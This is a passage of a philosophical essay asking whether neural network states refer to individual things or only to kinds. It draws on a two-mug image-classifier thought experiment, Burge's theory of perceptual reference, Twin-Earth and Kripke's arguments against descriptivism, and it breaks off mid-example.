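# Whether neural network representations refer to particular things or only to kinds

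## Particulars, kinds and the states of a network

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers describe its internal states as representations, saying that a certain pattern of numbers represents a mug, a bridge or a person. The state might be about one individual mug, such as the one on somebody's desk, or about mugs in general. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how words and thoughts pick out single individuals, and the same question arises for the states of a network.

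A *particular* is an individual thing or event, such as this mug or last night's storm. A *kind* is something many particulars can share, such as being a mug. Properties like blueness can be shared in the same way.

Two mugs, A and B, come from the same production run and look identical. A photographer puts A on a table and takes a picture, then replaces it with B in exactly the same place and takes another. A real camera would add a little noise, but we can assume this one doesn't, so the two image files match pixel for pixel. An image classifier, which is a network that assigns a label to each picture, receives A's file and then B's. With its settings fixed, it computes the same thing from the same input, so it enters the same internal state and returns the label "mug" both times. Which mug, if either, was each state about? Perhaps the state was about A on the first run and B on the second,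 since those were the mugs in front of the camera. Or perhaps on both runs it was only about there being some mug.

Philosophers of perception debate a similar case. *Perceptual Particularity* (Schellenberg, 2016) describes a woman, Kim, who sees a cup. A qualitatively identical cup then replaces it without her noticing, and later she hallucinates a cup. Kim cannot tell the three experiences apart. Philosophers agree that the experiences have different causes, but disagree about whether the first two also differ as mental states. Particularists hold that the cup she sees is part of what makes her mental state the state it is, so swapping the cup changes the state. Generalists deny this. Schellenberg's argument concerns conscious perception, and we need not assume that a classifier is conscious, so applying either position to networks requires further argument.

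### Weights, activations and directions

The "internal state" in the mug example is a list of numbers. A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical *weight*. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the inputs 2 and 0.4 gets a sum of 0.6. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit passes on 0.6, which is its *activation*. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input.

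A layer with $N$ units produces $N$ activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in an $N$-dimensional space. Neuroscientists do the same with brains. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), for example, treats the average responses of $N$ neurons to a smell as one point in a "neural space". A *direction* in activation space is a fixed weighting of the units. If $a$ is the layer's list of activations and $v$ is a list of $N$ weights, scaled to length one, then $a \cdot v = a_1v_1 + \dots + a_Nv_N$ measures how far the point lies along $v$. Researchers look for useful directions by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations, say, whether a picture contains a mug. They can also push the activations along $v$ and check whether the output changes.

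All of these quantities are the same for the two photographs, including the point and its distance along every direction. So no probe, however well trained, could distinguish the run on A from the run on B.

### Vehicle and content, type and occurrence

Philosophers separate the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as ink on a page or a pattern of activations. The content is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct. For example, a state with the content "there is a mug on the table" is wrong if the table is empty. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that "feature" sometimes names the vehicle and sometimes the content, so in machine learning "the mug feature" can mean a direction in activation space or the property of being a mug. In the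 two-mug example, the vehicles match by construction, but it is disputed whether their contents match as well.

Vehicles also come in types and occurrences. In the sentence "a mug is a mug", the word type "mug" occurs twice. (Philosophers usually call an occurrence a token, but in work on language models a token is a chunk of text.) The pattern that both photographs produce is one type of state, which occurs once in the run on A and once in the run on B.

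The claim that networks represent "only types" has two readings. It can mean that their states represent kinds and never individuals, or that only the type of state has content and a single occurrence contributes nothing of its own. Neither claim implies the other. The name "Kyoto" has its content as a type, since every ordinary occurrence stands for the same city, but a city is a particular. The word "that" picks out nothing as a type, and only an occurrence of it, with a speaker pointing at something, singles anything out.

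Emma Borg defends something like the second reading in the debate about large language models, the networks that learn to predict text. According to Millière and Buckner, she argues that the outputs of these models have "type-level" content, which they inherit by deferring to the community of human speakers. Her claim is about the words the models produce, not their activations. It also allows for reference to individuals, since the community's words include names.

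The second reading rules out the answer "A the first time, B the second" for the mugs, because one type of state would have the same content on both runs. It still allows the answer "A both times". Suppose the training pictures had included thousands of photographs of mug A, all labelled "Anna's mug", and the classifier had learned to apply that label. One could then argue that the type of state represents A and that the run on B is a mistake.

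### Three questions

Three questions about the classifier's state need separate answers:

1. *Content.* Does the state represent anything, or does it merely respond to its input?
2. *Determinacy.* If it represents a kind, is there a fact about which kind: mug, say, and not mug-or-bowl?
3. *Reference.* Does an occurrence of the state pick out a particular, and if so, which one?

Reference, in this narrow sense, is the relation between an occurrence of a representation and the particular it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) also uses the word for relations to properties, and many writers on networks use it even more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, starts from the idea that a representation is an internal state that "has content or meaning, or refers to or stands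 in for" something. This is a sensible starting point for a survey of three fields, but it does not distinguish content from reference.

How hard the content question is depends on what one means by "representation". Millière and Buckner observe that machine learning practitioners often apply the word to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this usage for engineering, where it lets people describe and compare the insides of models without first settling what determines content. They object when researchers start from the engineering notion and end up claiming that models represent the structure of reality. Yetman is more critical and thinks that the word, used this loosely, no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind.

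Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually ask for more. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of content have converged on requiring that the state carry information about the thing and that the system use that information in further processing. A good theory must also explain how the state could be wrong, because a state that can never misrepresent is hard to distinguish from a mere effect of its causes.

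Baker and colleagues find three levels of usage rather than two camps. At the lowest level, a representation only has to carry information, so any non-constant function of some data counts as representing that data. At the middle level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or available in a format the system could use. The typical evidence is a successful linear probe. At the highest level, the system must actually use the information, which researchers test by intervening on the state and looking for changes downstream. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they find machine-learning work at all of them. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference poster, some visitors said they thought with a more demanding notion of representation than the one they used in publications, and none said the opposite. The sample was small and self-selected, but it suggests that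 researchers who use the term loosely in print may have a stricter notion in mind.

The mug classifier could plausibly meet a strict standard for representation. Its state carries information about whether a mug is present, and if pushing the activations along the right direction makes the label "mug" appear or disappear, the network also uses that information. Yetman sets out four conditions that together suffice for representation: the state carries information, the system can exploit that information, robust behaviour depends on exploiting it, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman argues that language models sometimes meet these conditions, but stays neutral on whether the models represent features of text or of the wider world. So one can accept that a network's states have content while leaving open how determinate that content is.

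What a state represents may also be indeterminate. If a bowl in poor light puts the classifier into its mug state, the state may represent mugs and have misfired, or it may represent mugs-or-bowls and be correct. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren illustrate it with a horse that triggers somebody's dog state. They add that a causal path has many points along it. The light reflected by the mug and the image on the sensor also cause the classifier's state, so it is unclear why the state should represent the mug rather than one of these. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it acquired the function of responding to, through evolution or, in a network's case, through training. For a classifier whose trainers rewarded the label "mug" on pictures of mugs, this account favours mugs over mugs-or-bowls, at least if the training pictures included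 enough bowls.

It may not favour them over everything else. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog, whose brain has cells that respond to small dark moving spots and drive its strike at prey. Decades of experiments have not settled whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects". There may be a fact that nobody has found, or there may be no fact to find. The content is indeterminate only in the second case.

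Even if the state has content, and that content concerns mugs rather than mugs-or-bowls or patterns of light, the run on A could still have either of two contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes both for human experience. A *singular* content contains the object itself together with a property. For the classifier, it would be A plus the property of being a mug on one run, and B plus the same property on the other. An *existential* content is only that there is something of the kind in a certain place ("there is a mug in the middle of the scene"), and it would be the same on both runs. Both contents involve the same determinate kind, so agreement about the kind does not determine which one the state has.

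Whether the content is existential or singular affects when the state is correct. Suppose a white mug sits under a blue lamp with a blue mug hidden directly behind it, and the network's state attributes blueness as well as mughood. The existential content, "There is a blue mug in front of the camera", is true because of the hidden mug, which does not appear in the picture. But the singular content is false because it attributes blueness to the white mug.

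According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who describe experience in these terms prefer the existential version. One of their reasons, which fits the mugs well, is that two experiences of different objects, such as twins, can present the world as being the same way. Schellenberg replies that generalism cannot adequately explain how perceivers come to know things about *this* pen as opposed to some pen or other. Her reply relies on what people know about the objects around them, and a classifier that outputs one label per picture has no obvious counterpart to such knowledge. Many philosophers hold that perception has both general and particular elements. Tyler Burge, for example, separates a general element from its application to a particular. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) summarises his view as being that representing objective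 particulars is part of what perception is.

Checking that only one mug is present does not distinguish A from B. *Show me the cup* (2016), which proposes a neural network model of reference, divides the task into recognising the right sort of thing and finding exactly one such thing in the scene. The phrase "the pencil" therefore fails when there are three pencils on the table. But each of the two photographs shows exactly one mug, so the check succeeds on both runs and gives the same result.

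Yetman measures the information that a state carries by mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Let $M$ be which of the two mugs the photographer used, with equal chances, and let $R$ be the classifier's state. The uncertainty about the mug is one bit before anyone looks at the state, and it is still one bit afterwards because the state is the same for both mugs. So $I(M,R) = 1 - 1 = 0$, which means the state carries no information about which mug it was.

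This does not show that the state refers to neither mug. Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient for representation and takes no stand on whether they are necessary. Mutual information also describes how two variables are related over a range of possible runs, while the reference question concerns a single run. On the first run, A, not B, reflected the light into the camera. Causal theories of reference try to say when such a fact determines what an occurrence refers to. Similarly, a person who says "that" in front of A, and later in front of B, may make exactly the same sound both times, but this does not show that the word picked out neither mug.

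## Burge's distinction between general content and its application

The philosopher Tyler Burge opens *Other Bodies* (1982) with an example that has the same structure as the two mugs in front of the camera. Alfred looks at an apple and correctly believes that it is wholesome. If someone had put a different apple there, one that looked identical but had rotted inside, Alfred would have had the same experiences, inner causal states and dispositions to act, but his belief would have been false. Burge concludes that Alfred's belief has the same content in both situations, and that Alfred makes "contextually different applications of that content to different entities".

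This splits the question about Alfred in two. The first question is how he comes to have thoughts with the content "apple" or "wholesome". The second is how that content comes to apply, on this occasion, to one apple and not the other. Burge thinks things outside Alfred matter to both, but in different ways.

### The form "that F"

Burge developed the distinction most fully for perception. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that every perceptual state has two elements. The singular element is meant to pick out the particular that the perceiver sees, hears or feels, though it can fail. The general element, which Burge calls an *attributive*, attributes a kind, property or relation to that particular. In the abstracts of his Paris lectures, published in the Institut Jean Nicod's *Prix et Conférences Jean Nicod 2010*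 (2010), he gives the structure as roughly "that F". If you see a red sphere, "red" and "sphere" are the attributives, and "that" stands for the singular element.

An *application* is an occurrence of the singular element. Openshaw and Weksler explain in *A puzzle about seeing for representationalism* that Burge treats applications as occurrences because the type "that" gets a referent only in a context of use, in particular through causal relations to the object that triggers the occurrence.

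Burge thinks perception has the form of a noun phrase, such as "that red sphere", rather than a sentence. The simplest perceptual belief is more complex, with roughly the form F(that G). In "that sphere is red", the attributive "sphere" helps pick out the object, and the thinker predicates "red" of it. Burge calls the role of "red" here *pure attribution* and finds it only in propositional thought.

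Burge's use of the word "content" shifted. In *Other Bodies* it covers what stays the same between the two apples, but in his later work it also includes the applications, so whether Alfred's two states have "the same content" depends partly on which text one follows. Neither usage includes the apple itself in the content. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*, explains that the elements of perceptual content are ways of presenting objects and properties, and that the objects themselves matter only to whether the state is accurate. "General content" here means just the attributive part.

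A belief that involves an application to some object is *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". Other beliefs are *de dicto*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* illustrates the contrast with "that red sphere" and "the shortest spy in all the world in 2019". A detective who has no idea who the shortest spy is can still think that the shortest spy must be rich. The thought concerns whoever satisfies the description, and the detective needs no contact with that person. If someone shorter had been a spy that year, the thought would have concerned them instead. Many objects are red spheres, so to think of a particular one as "that red sphere", the thinker has to stand in some relation to it that they don't stand in to the rest.

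Burge's paper "Belief De Re" (1977) expresses this difference in logical terms. An open sentence such as $W(x)$, "x is wholesome", has a free variable and is neither true nor false until $x$ has a value. Alfred's context supplies the value. If it is the good apple $a_1$, then $W(a_1)$ is true, and if it is the rotten apple $a_2$, then $W(a_2)$ is false. The detective's thought leaves no variable free. With $S$ for being a spy in 2019 and $R$ for being rich, one can write it as

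$$\exists x\,[\,S(x) \land \forall y\,((S(y) \land y \neq x) \rightarrow x \text{ is shorter than } y) \land R(x)\,]$$

Its truth depends on which people have which properties, and the detective's own situation has nothing left to supply.

In the same paper Burge argued that anyone with *de dicto* beliefs must also have *de re* beliefs, but that someone can have *de re* beliefs without *de dicto* ones. This is surprising if one assumes that representing kinds is basic and referring to individuals comes later. For Burge, attributives in perception are always used in an application. An existential content ("there is a mug in the scene") needs a quantifier, and according to Coliva, Burge holds that nobody perceives logical constants. To use "mug" without applying it to something in the context, a creature needs propositional thought, which Burge argues requires a capacity for deductive inference.

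Burge wrote about animals and people, so applying his account to networks is an inference from his work, not his view. If it does apply, interpreting the mug classifier's state as "there is a mug" credits the classifier with more logical structure than interpreting it as "that mug". Burge also recognises some states that are neither perceptual nor propositional, whose attributives neither guide an application nor attribute anything. The classifier's "mug" state may be one of these, in which case neither interpretation would fit.

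### How attributives guide reference

"Five Theses on De Re States and Attitudes" (2009) sets out how general content and its application work together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Burge, perception never picks an object out "neat", but always as something, such as round or moving. The perceiver or the perceptual system also uses these attributives to *guide* the reference by restricting what the application could pick out. When a mug stands in front of a striped curtain, for example, light from both reaches the eye, and attributing a compact, rounded shape restricts the application to the mug.

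For the reference to succeed, at least one attributive must also be true of the object. Somebody who sees a white mug under a blue lamp may be wrong about its colour but right that it is a mug. Even an attributive that guides the reference can be false of the object, as long as another is true. For reference to bodies, Burge requires the visual system to get at least some very general shape information right, such as that the thing is bounded or holds together.

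Successful perceptual reference to an object requires both the right sort of causal relation to the object and an attributive that is true of it. The second requirement is weak. When someone sees a mug lit by a lamp, the lamp is also a cause of the perception, and the attributive "bounded" is true of the lamp as well as the mug. So it must be mostly the causal requirement that rules out the lamp, and requiring a true attributive does not specify which sort of causal relation is the right one.

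Burge infers from the same requirement that if you perceive something as a trackable, integral body, you can know *a priori* that if it exists, it is trackable and integral. His remaining thesis is a general account of *de re* representation that also covers cases outside perception. Roughly, an element of a thought is *de re* if it purports to refer without describing, and if the thinker has the competence to attribute properties to the object without inference.

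In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green criticise the claim about guidance in detail. They begin with a chameleon that turns from bright chartreuse to a dull green while you watch. You see one animal change colour, so your visual system must represent the animal separately from its colour. Their account is consistent with Burge's claim that every perceptual reference is guided by some attributive. They reject the converse, that every attributive guides reference. They tentatively ascribe this converse claim to Burge, citing passages such as "[e]very perceptual attributive accompanies and guides a contextual singular perceptual application".

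To test this, Quilty-Dunn and Green assume that if an attributive guides reference, then the processes that select an object, or track it as it moves and changes, must use that attributive. These processes sometimes use colour. In an experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues, people moved their eyes to one disc in a ring of coloured discs. On some trials the ring rotated during the eye movement, so their gaze landed halfway between the target and a neighbour. The first corrective movement reached the target 98% of the time, although only colour could distinguish it from the neighbour. Colour made no such difference in a tracking task by Zhou and colleagues, where people followed several moving items that kept changing their surface properties. Turning a circle into a square did not disrupt tracking either, but punching a hole in the circle did. Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that the visual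 system uses different attributives in different contexts, depending on how reliably a feature indicates identity and on what the perceiver is attending to or holding in memory.

Burge separates perception from thought by the rule that perceptual attributives always help to pick something out, as "green" does in "that green animal". If some perceptual attributives don't do this, they look more like the predicate in "that animal is green", and perception may contain predicates.

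Burge has some possible replies, several of which Quilty-Dunn and Green raise themselves. He takes guidance to be a primitive notion, so he might reject their test, although he also ties guidance to the "functional importance" an attributive has in determining the referent. Or he might say that colour helps the visual system lock on to an object even when colour plays no part in keeping hold of it. The second reply seems better to me, because most of the evidence concerns keeping hold of objects and the extension to locking on is an inference.

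The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn goes to the opposite extreme. He thinks the visual system picks out objects through a "brute causal mechanism", without first attributing anything to them. On his view, a present cause could secure reference without general content. The experiment with the discs suggests that he is wrong about how people keep track of an object, but it is less direct evidence about how they pick one out in the first place.

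### When the application picks out nothing

A person who hallucinates a red sphere is in a state of the form "that red sphere", but the application picks out nothing. Burge still counts this as representation because the singular element has the function of picking something out, even when it fails to do so. According to Coliva, Burge holds that a perceptual state can represent there being a particular when there is none, provided that the perceiver is or has been in causal contact with some aspects of the physical environment.

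A real red sphere might happen to be exactly where the person seems to see one, but hidden from view. Like the blue mug hidden behind the white one, it would not make the state accurate. The person's application does not pick out the hidden sphere, because that sphere played no part in causing the experience.

Strictly speaking, a failed reference is not *de re*, because there is no thing for it to be about. Burge therefore calls such states "proleptically" *de re*, meaning that they purport to refer whether or not they succeed. He makes a separate allowance for people who depend on others for their reference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their thoughts can be *de re* even when none of their own attributives is true of the object. Suppose a birdwatcher tells you about a bird she can see, and you misunderstand everything she says. You might still be thinking about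 that bird, because your thought depends on her perception of it. This allowance matters for names, which people often learn from others.

### Whether the object is part of the experience

Disjunctivists think that Burge's treatment of hallucination gets perception wrong. They hold that genuine perceptions differ in kind from illusions and hallucinations, even when the perceiver cannot tell them apart. Paul Snowdon, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that the experience in perception "in its nature reaches out to and involves the perceived external object". If he is right, the general content that a perception shares with a hallucination leaves out something essential to the perception.

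Burge's main reply, in "Disjunctivism and Perceptual Psychology" (2005), appeals to perceptual psychology, which explains how a visual system gets from the light on the retina to a perceptual state. According to Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, Burge takes this science to be committed to the principle that genuine perceptions and misperceptions produced by the same stimuli must be, or involve, perceptual states of the same kind. A real sphere and an illusion can send the same light to the eye, so Burge argues that they produce the same kind of state. He considers disjunctivism's conflict with this science its "main defect". John McDowell defended his own disjunctivism against the charge, and Burge answered in 2011, objecting above all to McDowell's claim that perceptual psychology is irrelevant.

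I think the argument from psychology establishes less than Burge wants. It may well show that the perception and the hallucination share a kind. But a banknote and a perfect forgery also share a kind, since both are pieces of paper with a certain pattern, and they still differ in whether a central bank issued them. A disjunctivist can likewise say that the perception belongs to a further kind that excludes the hallucination. The main issue is whether this further kind explains anything, and whether that is a question for psychology.

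Burge has other objections to direct realists, who try to understand perception purely as a relation between a perceiver and the objects perceived, without representational content. His lecture "Origins of Perception", translated into Portuguese by Barcellos (2026) as *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, names Michael Martin and John Campbell as examples. Burge argues that there are indefinitely many ways of perceiving any one attribute, and that the science of perception mainly studies these ways. He also argues that a pure relation cannot adequately explain cases in which there is nothing to perceive. His third objection is that when you see a mug without your glasses, the blur belongs to how you see the mug and corresponds to nothing in the world.

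On Schellenberg's particularism, swapping the cup in front of Kim changes her mental state. In *Other Bodies*, by contrast, Burge argues that Alfred is in the same mental state with either of the two apples, because the difference between them has no immediate bearing on explaining his behaviour or judging how rational he is. Schellenberg's objection about knowledge of *this* pen has less force against Burge than against other generalists, because Burge thinks a perceptual belief can get its referent from the application in perception.

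Burge and the particularists can agree that Kim's first perception is of one cup and her second is of the other. They disagree about whether the two perceptions are the same kind of mental state. So we can ask which particular an occurrence refers to without settling their dispute.

### Why the general content "water" depends on the environment

Burge's view, *anti-individualism*, is that what most representational states represent depends partly on relations to things outside the individual. He wrote *Other Bodies* largely to show that the environment helps determine general content itself, as well as what that content applies to. Alfred's case therefore doesn't show that his general content belongs to him alone.

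His argument adapts Hilary Putnam's story of Twin-Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water, but it is a different substance, which Putnam calls XYZ. Adam lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin-Earth with the same experiences, movements and dispositions. Neither knows any chemistry. The argument has three steps:

1. Adam can have thoughts about water although he doesn't know what water is made of. He hopes, for instance, that there is some water within twenty miles.
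2. Now suppose that everything about Adam stays the same, except that the liquid around him and his community is XYZ. He couldn't tell the difference, and the beliefs he expresses with the word "water" are as true of XYZ as his original beliefs were of water. This is his counterpart's situation.
3. In that second situation he could not have thoughts about water as such, because neither he nor anyone he learned from has had anything to do with water.

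So the two men have different thoughts, although they match in every respect you can describe without mentioning their surroundings. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two cannot really be physical duplicates, but Burge points out that the argument also works with aluminium.

The third step rests on an intuition, for which *Other Bodies* gives two reasons. First, it would be a mystery how the man on Twin-Earth had acquired the concept of water, since there is no water there and no word that means water. Second, if he did have the concept, many of his ordinary beliefs would be false, such as his belief that there is water in the nearest river. It would be odd to call his beliefs false and Adam's true when both formed them in the same way and with the same success.

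Jerry Fodor resisted the conclusion because he thought that people on Twin-Earth do think that water is wet, and that their thought is about XYZ. This makes the water case like the apples case, with one content and two applications. Putnam's own suggestion that "water" contains a hidden indexical, meaning something like "the same liquid as the stuff around here", has the same effect.

Burge replies that "water" does not behave like "this" or "here". Suppose that Adam travels to Twin-Earth, points at a river of XYZ and says in English, "Water flows in that stream." His sentence is false, because there is no water in the stream. If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff around here", the sentence would be true, because "here" would refer to Twin-Earth. "Water" therefore keeps its meaning when Adam travels, unlike "that", whose referent depends on the occasion of use. So a different apple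 would change only what Alfred's content applies to, whereas the difference between the two liquids gives Adam and his counterpart different general contents.

Adam could have the concept of water without ever having touched it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thinker could meet Burge's conditions through causal contact with samples, by learning the concept from other people, or by theorising about the substance. For example, a chemist in a world without water might work out that H₂O is possible and think about it. The thinker still needs some connection to the environment or to other people, but it can be quite indirect.

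Burge later gave a more general argument that does not depend on words. It concludes that the identity of perceptual states that represent the environment depends on causal relations between individuals and the environment. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge locates these relations either in the individual's learning history or in the evolution of the inherited perceptual system.

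Stimulation alone does not determine the content of a perception. A small sphere nearby and a large one far away can cast the same pattern on the retina, and so can many stranger arrangements. In the interview Burge says that the best candidates for perceptual content are the sorts of properties that already mattered to simpler activities such as eating, mating and navigating. This makes ordinary bodies better candidates than patterns of light or undetached rabbit parts. The perceiver must also be able to discriminate the property through perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive something as the same under different conditions. He adds that two people can both perceive a fire engine as red even if red looks different to each of them, because red things have normally produced corresponding states in both people and in their ancestors.

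### Causes of a kind of state and causes of an occurrence

Burge's account therefore involves two kinds of cause. A *type-level cause* helped create a kind of state during evolution or learning. A *token-level cause* produces one occurrence of that state. When a fox sees a rabbit, the history of its visual system helps explain why it can see things as bodies, and the rabbit helps explain why it sees that particular body. Burge makes the role of the token-level cause explicit in *Origins of Objectivity*, where he holds that a perception can be accurate only if its object caused it.

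The token-level cause can be hard to identify. Openshaw and Weksler discuss Elizabeth Anscombe's case of a woman who looks into a stereoscope that shows one matchbox to her left eye and an exactly similar one to her right. The woman seems to see a single matchbox. Anscombe thought that the woman sees both, and Openshaw and Weksler agree. But the woman cannot think "that matchbox" about either one in particular, because every relevant relation she has to one she also has to the other. So an object can help cause an occurrence without being what a thought based on that occurrence refers to.

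The two sorts of cause can also vary separately in a network. This is an inference from Burge, who might well reject its starting point. He reserves "representation" for states whose accuracy conditions contribute substantively to scientific explanation, which he thinks excludes the chemical sensitivity of paramecia and the responses of water pumps to liquid levels. A mug classifier may not qualify either, but the inference assumes that it does.

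In an imaginary town, there are no mugs, only solid clay dummies that look exactly like mugs from the front. People there call the dummies "mugs" and train a classifier on photographs of them. By coincidence, their image files are identical to the ones that trained our classifier, and the two networks have identical weights. Given the same file, they enter the same internal state. If Burge's argument about water carries over, our network's state represents mugs and theirs represents dummies, because different things shaped the two kinds of state.

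Suppose we replace mug A with mug B in front of our classifier's camera, without changing the classifier. The general content stays the same but the token-level cause changes, so if the state refers to anything, it refers first to A and then to B. If we then replace B with a clay dummy, the general content still stays the same. The state would now refer to the dummy, if it refers at all, and wrongly attribute being a mug to it.

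A third network might get the same weights from a random number generator. It would sort photographs as well as ours does, but nothing in its history would connect its states with mugs, or with anyone who knew about mugs. By the same reasoning, its "mug" state would not represent mugs, at least not until it acquired a suitable history. So someone who holds that networks represent only kinds does not need token-level causes, but on an anti-individualist view they still need a type-level connection between the network and those kinds.

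## Whether a description or internal structure can fix a referent

Language models store a lot of information about the logician Kurt Gödel. If the information is detailed enough, perhaps only one person who ever lived fits it. A model could then single out Gödel simply by being in the right internal state. Gödel is causally connected to the model through what people wrote about him, but on this view that connection does not make the state about him. A model that got into the same state by accident would single him out equally well.

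### A universe that repeats itself

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1959 that descriptions cannot fix a referent by themselves. You may know that only one person in your part of the universe fits a description, but someone in another part may fit it too. Adding your surroundings to the description doesn't help, because the other part may repeat them. In *Singular Representation*, Openshaw (2018) imagines a spherical universe whose halves perfectly mirror each other, so that everything around you has a counterpart in the other half.

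One can set out the argument in six steps:

1. If a system has no causal link or other special relation to a thing, it can single the thing out only by a description, which lists kinds, properties and relations.
2. A description that fits a thing also fits an exact duplicate of it in duplicate surroundings.
3. There could be such a duplicate, so far away that it makes no difference to anything here.
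4. If there were one, the description would fit both things and single out neither.
5. But we would still be thinking about the things around us and not about their duplicates.
6. So something other than a description singles out the things we think about.

A network has a finite number of weights and activations, so any description it stores leaves out most of a thing's details. To fit the description, a duplicate only has to match the details that remain.

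Gareth Evans, whom Openshaw quotes, imagined an exact copy of the solar system somewhere in the universe and held that our thoughts would still be about the same objects as now. This is very plausible for people, but it is less clear that we can assume it about a network. Someone who doubts that a model's states are about particulars at all could accept every other step of the argument and conclude that the model singles out no particular thing. For networks, then, the argument shows only that if their states single out particulars as our thoughts do, something other than descriptions makes this possible.

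Strawson's own solution was to allow descriptions such as "the only mug around here". The word "here" gets its reference from where the speaker is, so the description doesn't fit the mug's counterpart in the other half of the universe. Descriptions in ordinary text often rely on names in a similar way. "The tallest tower in Paris" fits only one tower because "Paris" already refers to one city. A descriptivist who wants to do without any special relation to particulars can't use names or words like "here".

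Openshaw argues that Strawson's case doesn't even show that we need words like "here". A system might have only general sentences, such as "exactly one cat is hungry", whose truth depends on what is happening in the system's region. These sentences would concern our half of the universe and not the other, although no part of them refers to anything. If Openshaw is right, the possibility of duplicates shows that a thinker's location matters, but not that the thinker needs to refer to particulars or have a causal link to them.

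Even if the computer's location links the classifier's states to our half of the universe, location alone doesn't determine which of two mugs on the same table a state is about. Mug A and mug B stood in exactly the same place when the photographer took their pictures, and the computer that ran the classifier might have been in another country.

### Gödel and Schmidt

A descriptivist can reply that the mere possibility of duplicates doesn't matter. As far as anyone knows, the universe doesn't repeat itself, so a detailed enough description will fit only one thing. The description doesn't even need much detail, since 33 yes-or-no questions have $2^{33} \approx 8.6$ billion possible combinations of answers, more than the number of people alive. A language model that stores hundreds of facts about Gödel therefore has more than enough to distinguish him from everybody else.

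This doesn't help the mug classifier, whose state fits A and B equally well. But the proposal is worth taking seriously for language models, because it resembles what was once the leading theory of names. On that theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke gave several arguments against the theory in *Naming and Necessity*, and two of them are relevant here.

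A speaker can refer to someone without having a description that fits only that person. Theodore Sider's handout *Kripke against descriptivism* gives the example of Joe Shmoe, who has heard of Richard Feynman but knows only that he is some physicist. That description fits thousands of people, but Joe can still use the name to ask who Feynman was, and his question is about Feynman.

The other argument concerns a description that does fit exactly one person. Heck recounts it in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*. Kripke noted that many people have heard practically nothing about Gödel except that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. He imagined that a man named Schmidt had done the work, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and taken the credit. If names refer to whoever fits the associated description, these people would have been talking about Schmidt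 whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

The two interpretations also give different results for other sentences, such as "Gödel died in Princeton". If the name refers to Gödel, the sentence is true, because he did die there. If it refers to Schmidt, who died in Vienna, the sentence is false, and one would have to say that the speaker was wrong about where Schmidt died, despite never having heard of him.

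Philosophers say that a thing *satisfies* a description when it fits the description. In Kripke's story, Schmidt satisfies "the person who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic", but the name "Gödel" still refers to Gödel. Satisfaction depends only on which properties things have, as with the shortest spy. So even a description that fits exactly one thing doesn't show that a thinker who uses it refers to that thing.

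Descriptivists can loosen the theory so that a name refers to whoever satisfies *most* of the associated descriptions. A model that has stored Gödel's birthplace, his employer and the titles of his papers would then still refer to Gödel, even if Schmidt had proved the theorem. But if most of the stored descriptions were true of Schmidt, it would still seem natural to say that people had spread many falsehoods about Gödel and that the model reproduces them.

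Not everyone shares Kripke's judgement about the case. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses a study by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt. Stanley thinks the result, if correct, would be useful for showing which claims about names are most robust. He doubts that it has much broader significance, because Kripke had many other arguments. Joe Shmoe's question about Feynman, for instance, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about Schmidt. The study could also mean that some communities use names descriptively and others don't. A model's description of Gödel would then determine whom its word "Gödel" refers to only if the model used names descriptively.

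A descriptivist might instead use the description "the person from whom my use of the name 'Gödel' derives". This fits Gödel and not Schmidt, so it gives the result Kripke wanted. But it works only if there is a causal link from Gödel to the speaker, so it can't support the view that reference needs no such link.

### What a pattern of relations leaves open

Descriptions use words that already have meanings. For example, "the mug to the left of the bowl" relies on "mug" applying to mugs. The structure of a network's states, meaning the pattern of relations among them, might explain both meaning and reference. If that pattern matches a pattern in the world, perhaps each state represents whatever occupies the corresponding position.

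Bertrand Russell suggested a similar idea, that we can know only the structure of the physical world and not what has that structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that any collection of things has any structure you like, if it contains enough things.

For example, suppose that a network has states $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and that each state excites the ones after it. The relation holds for the pairs

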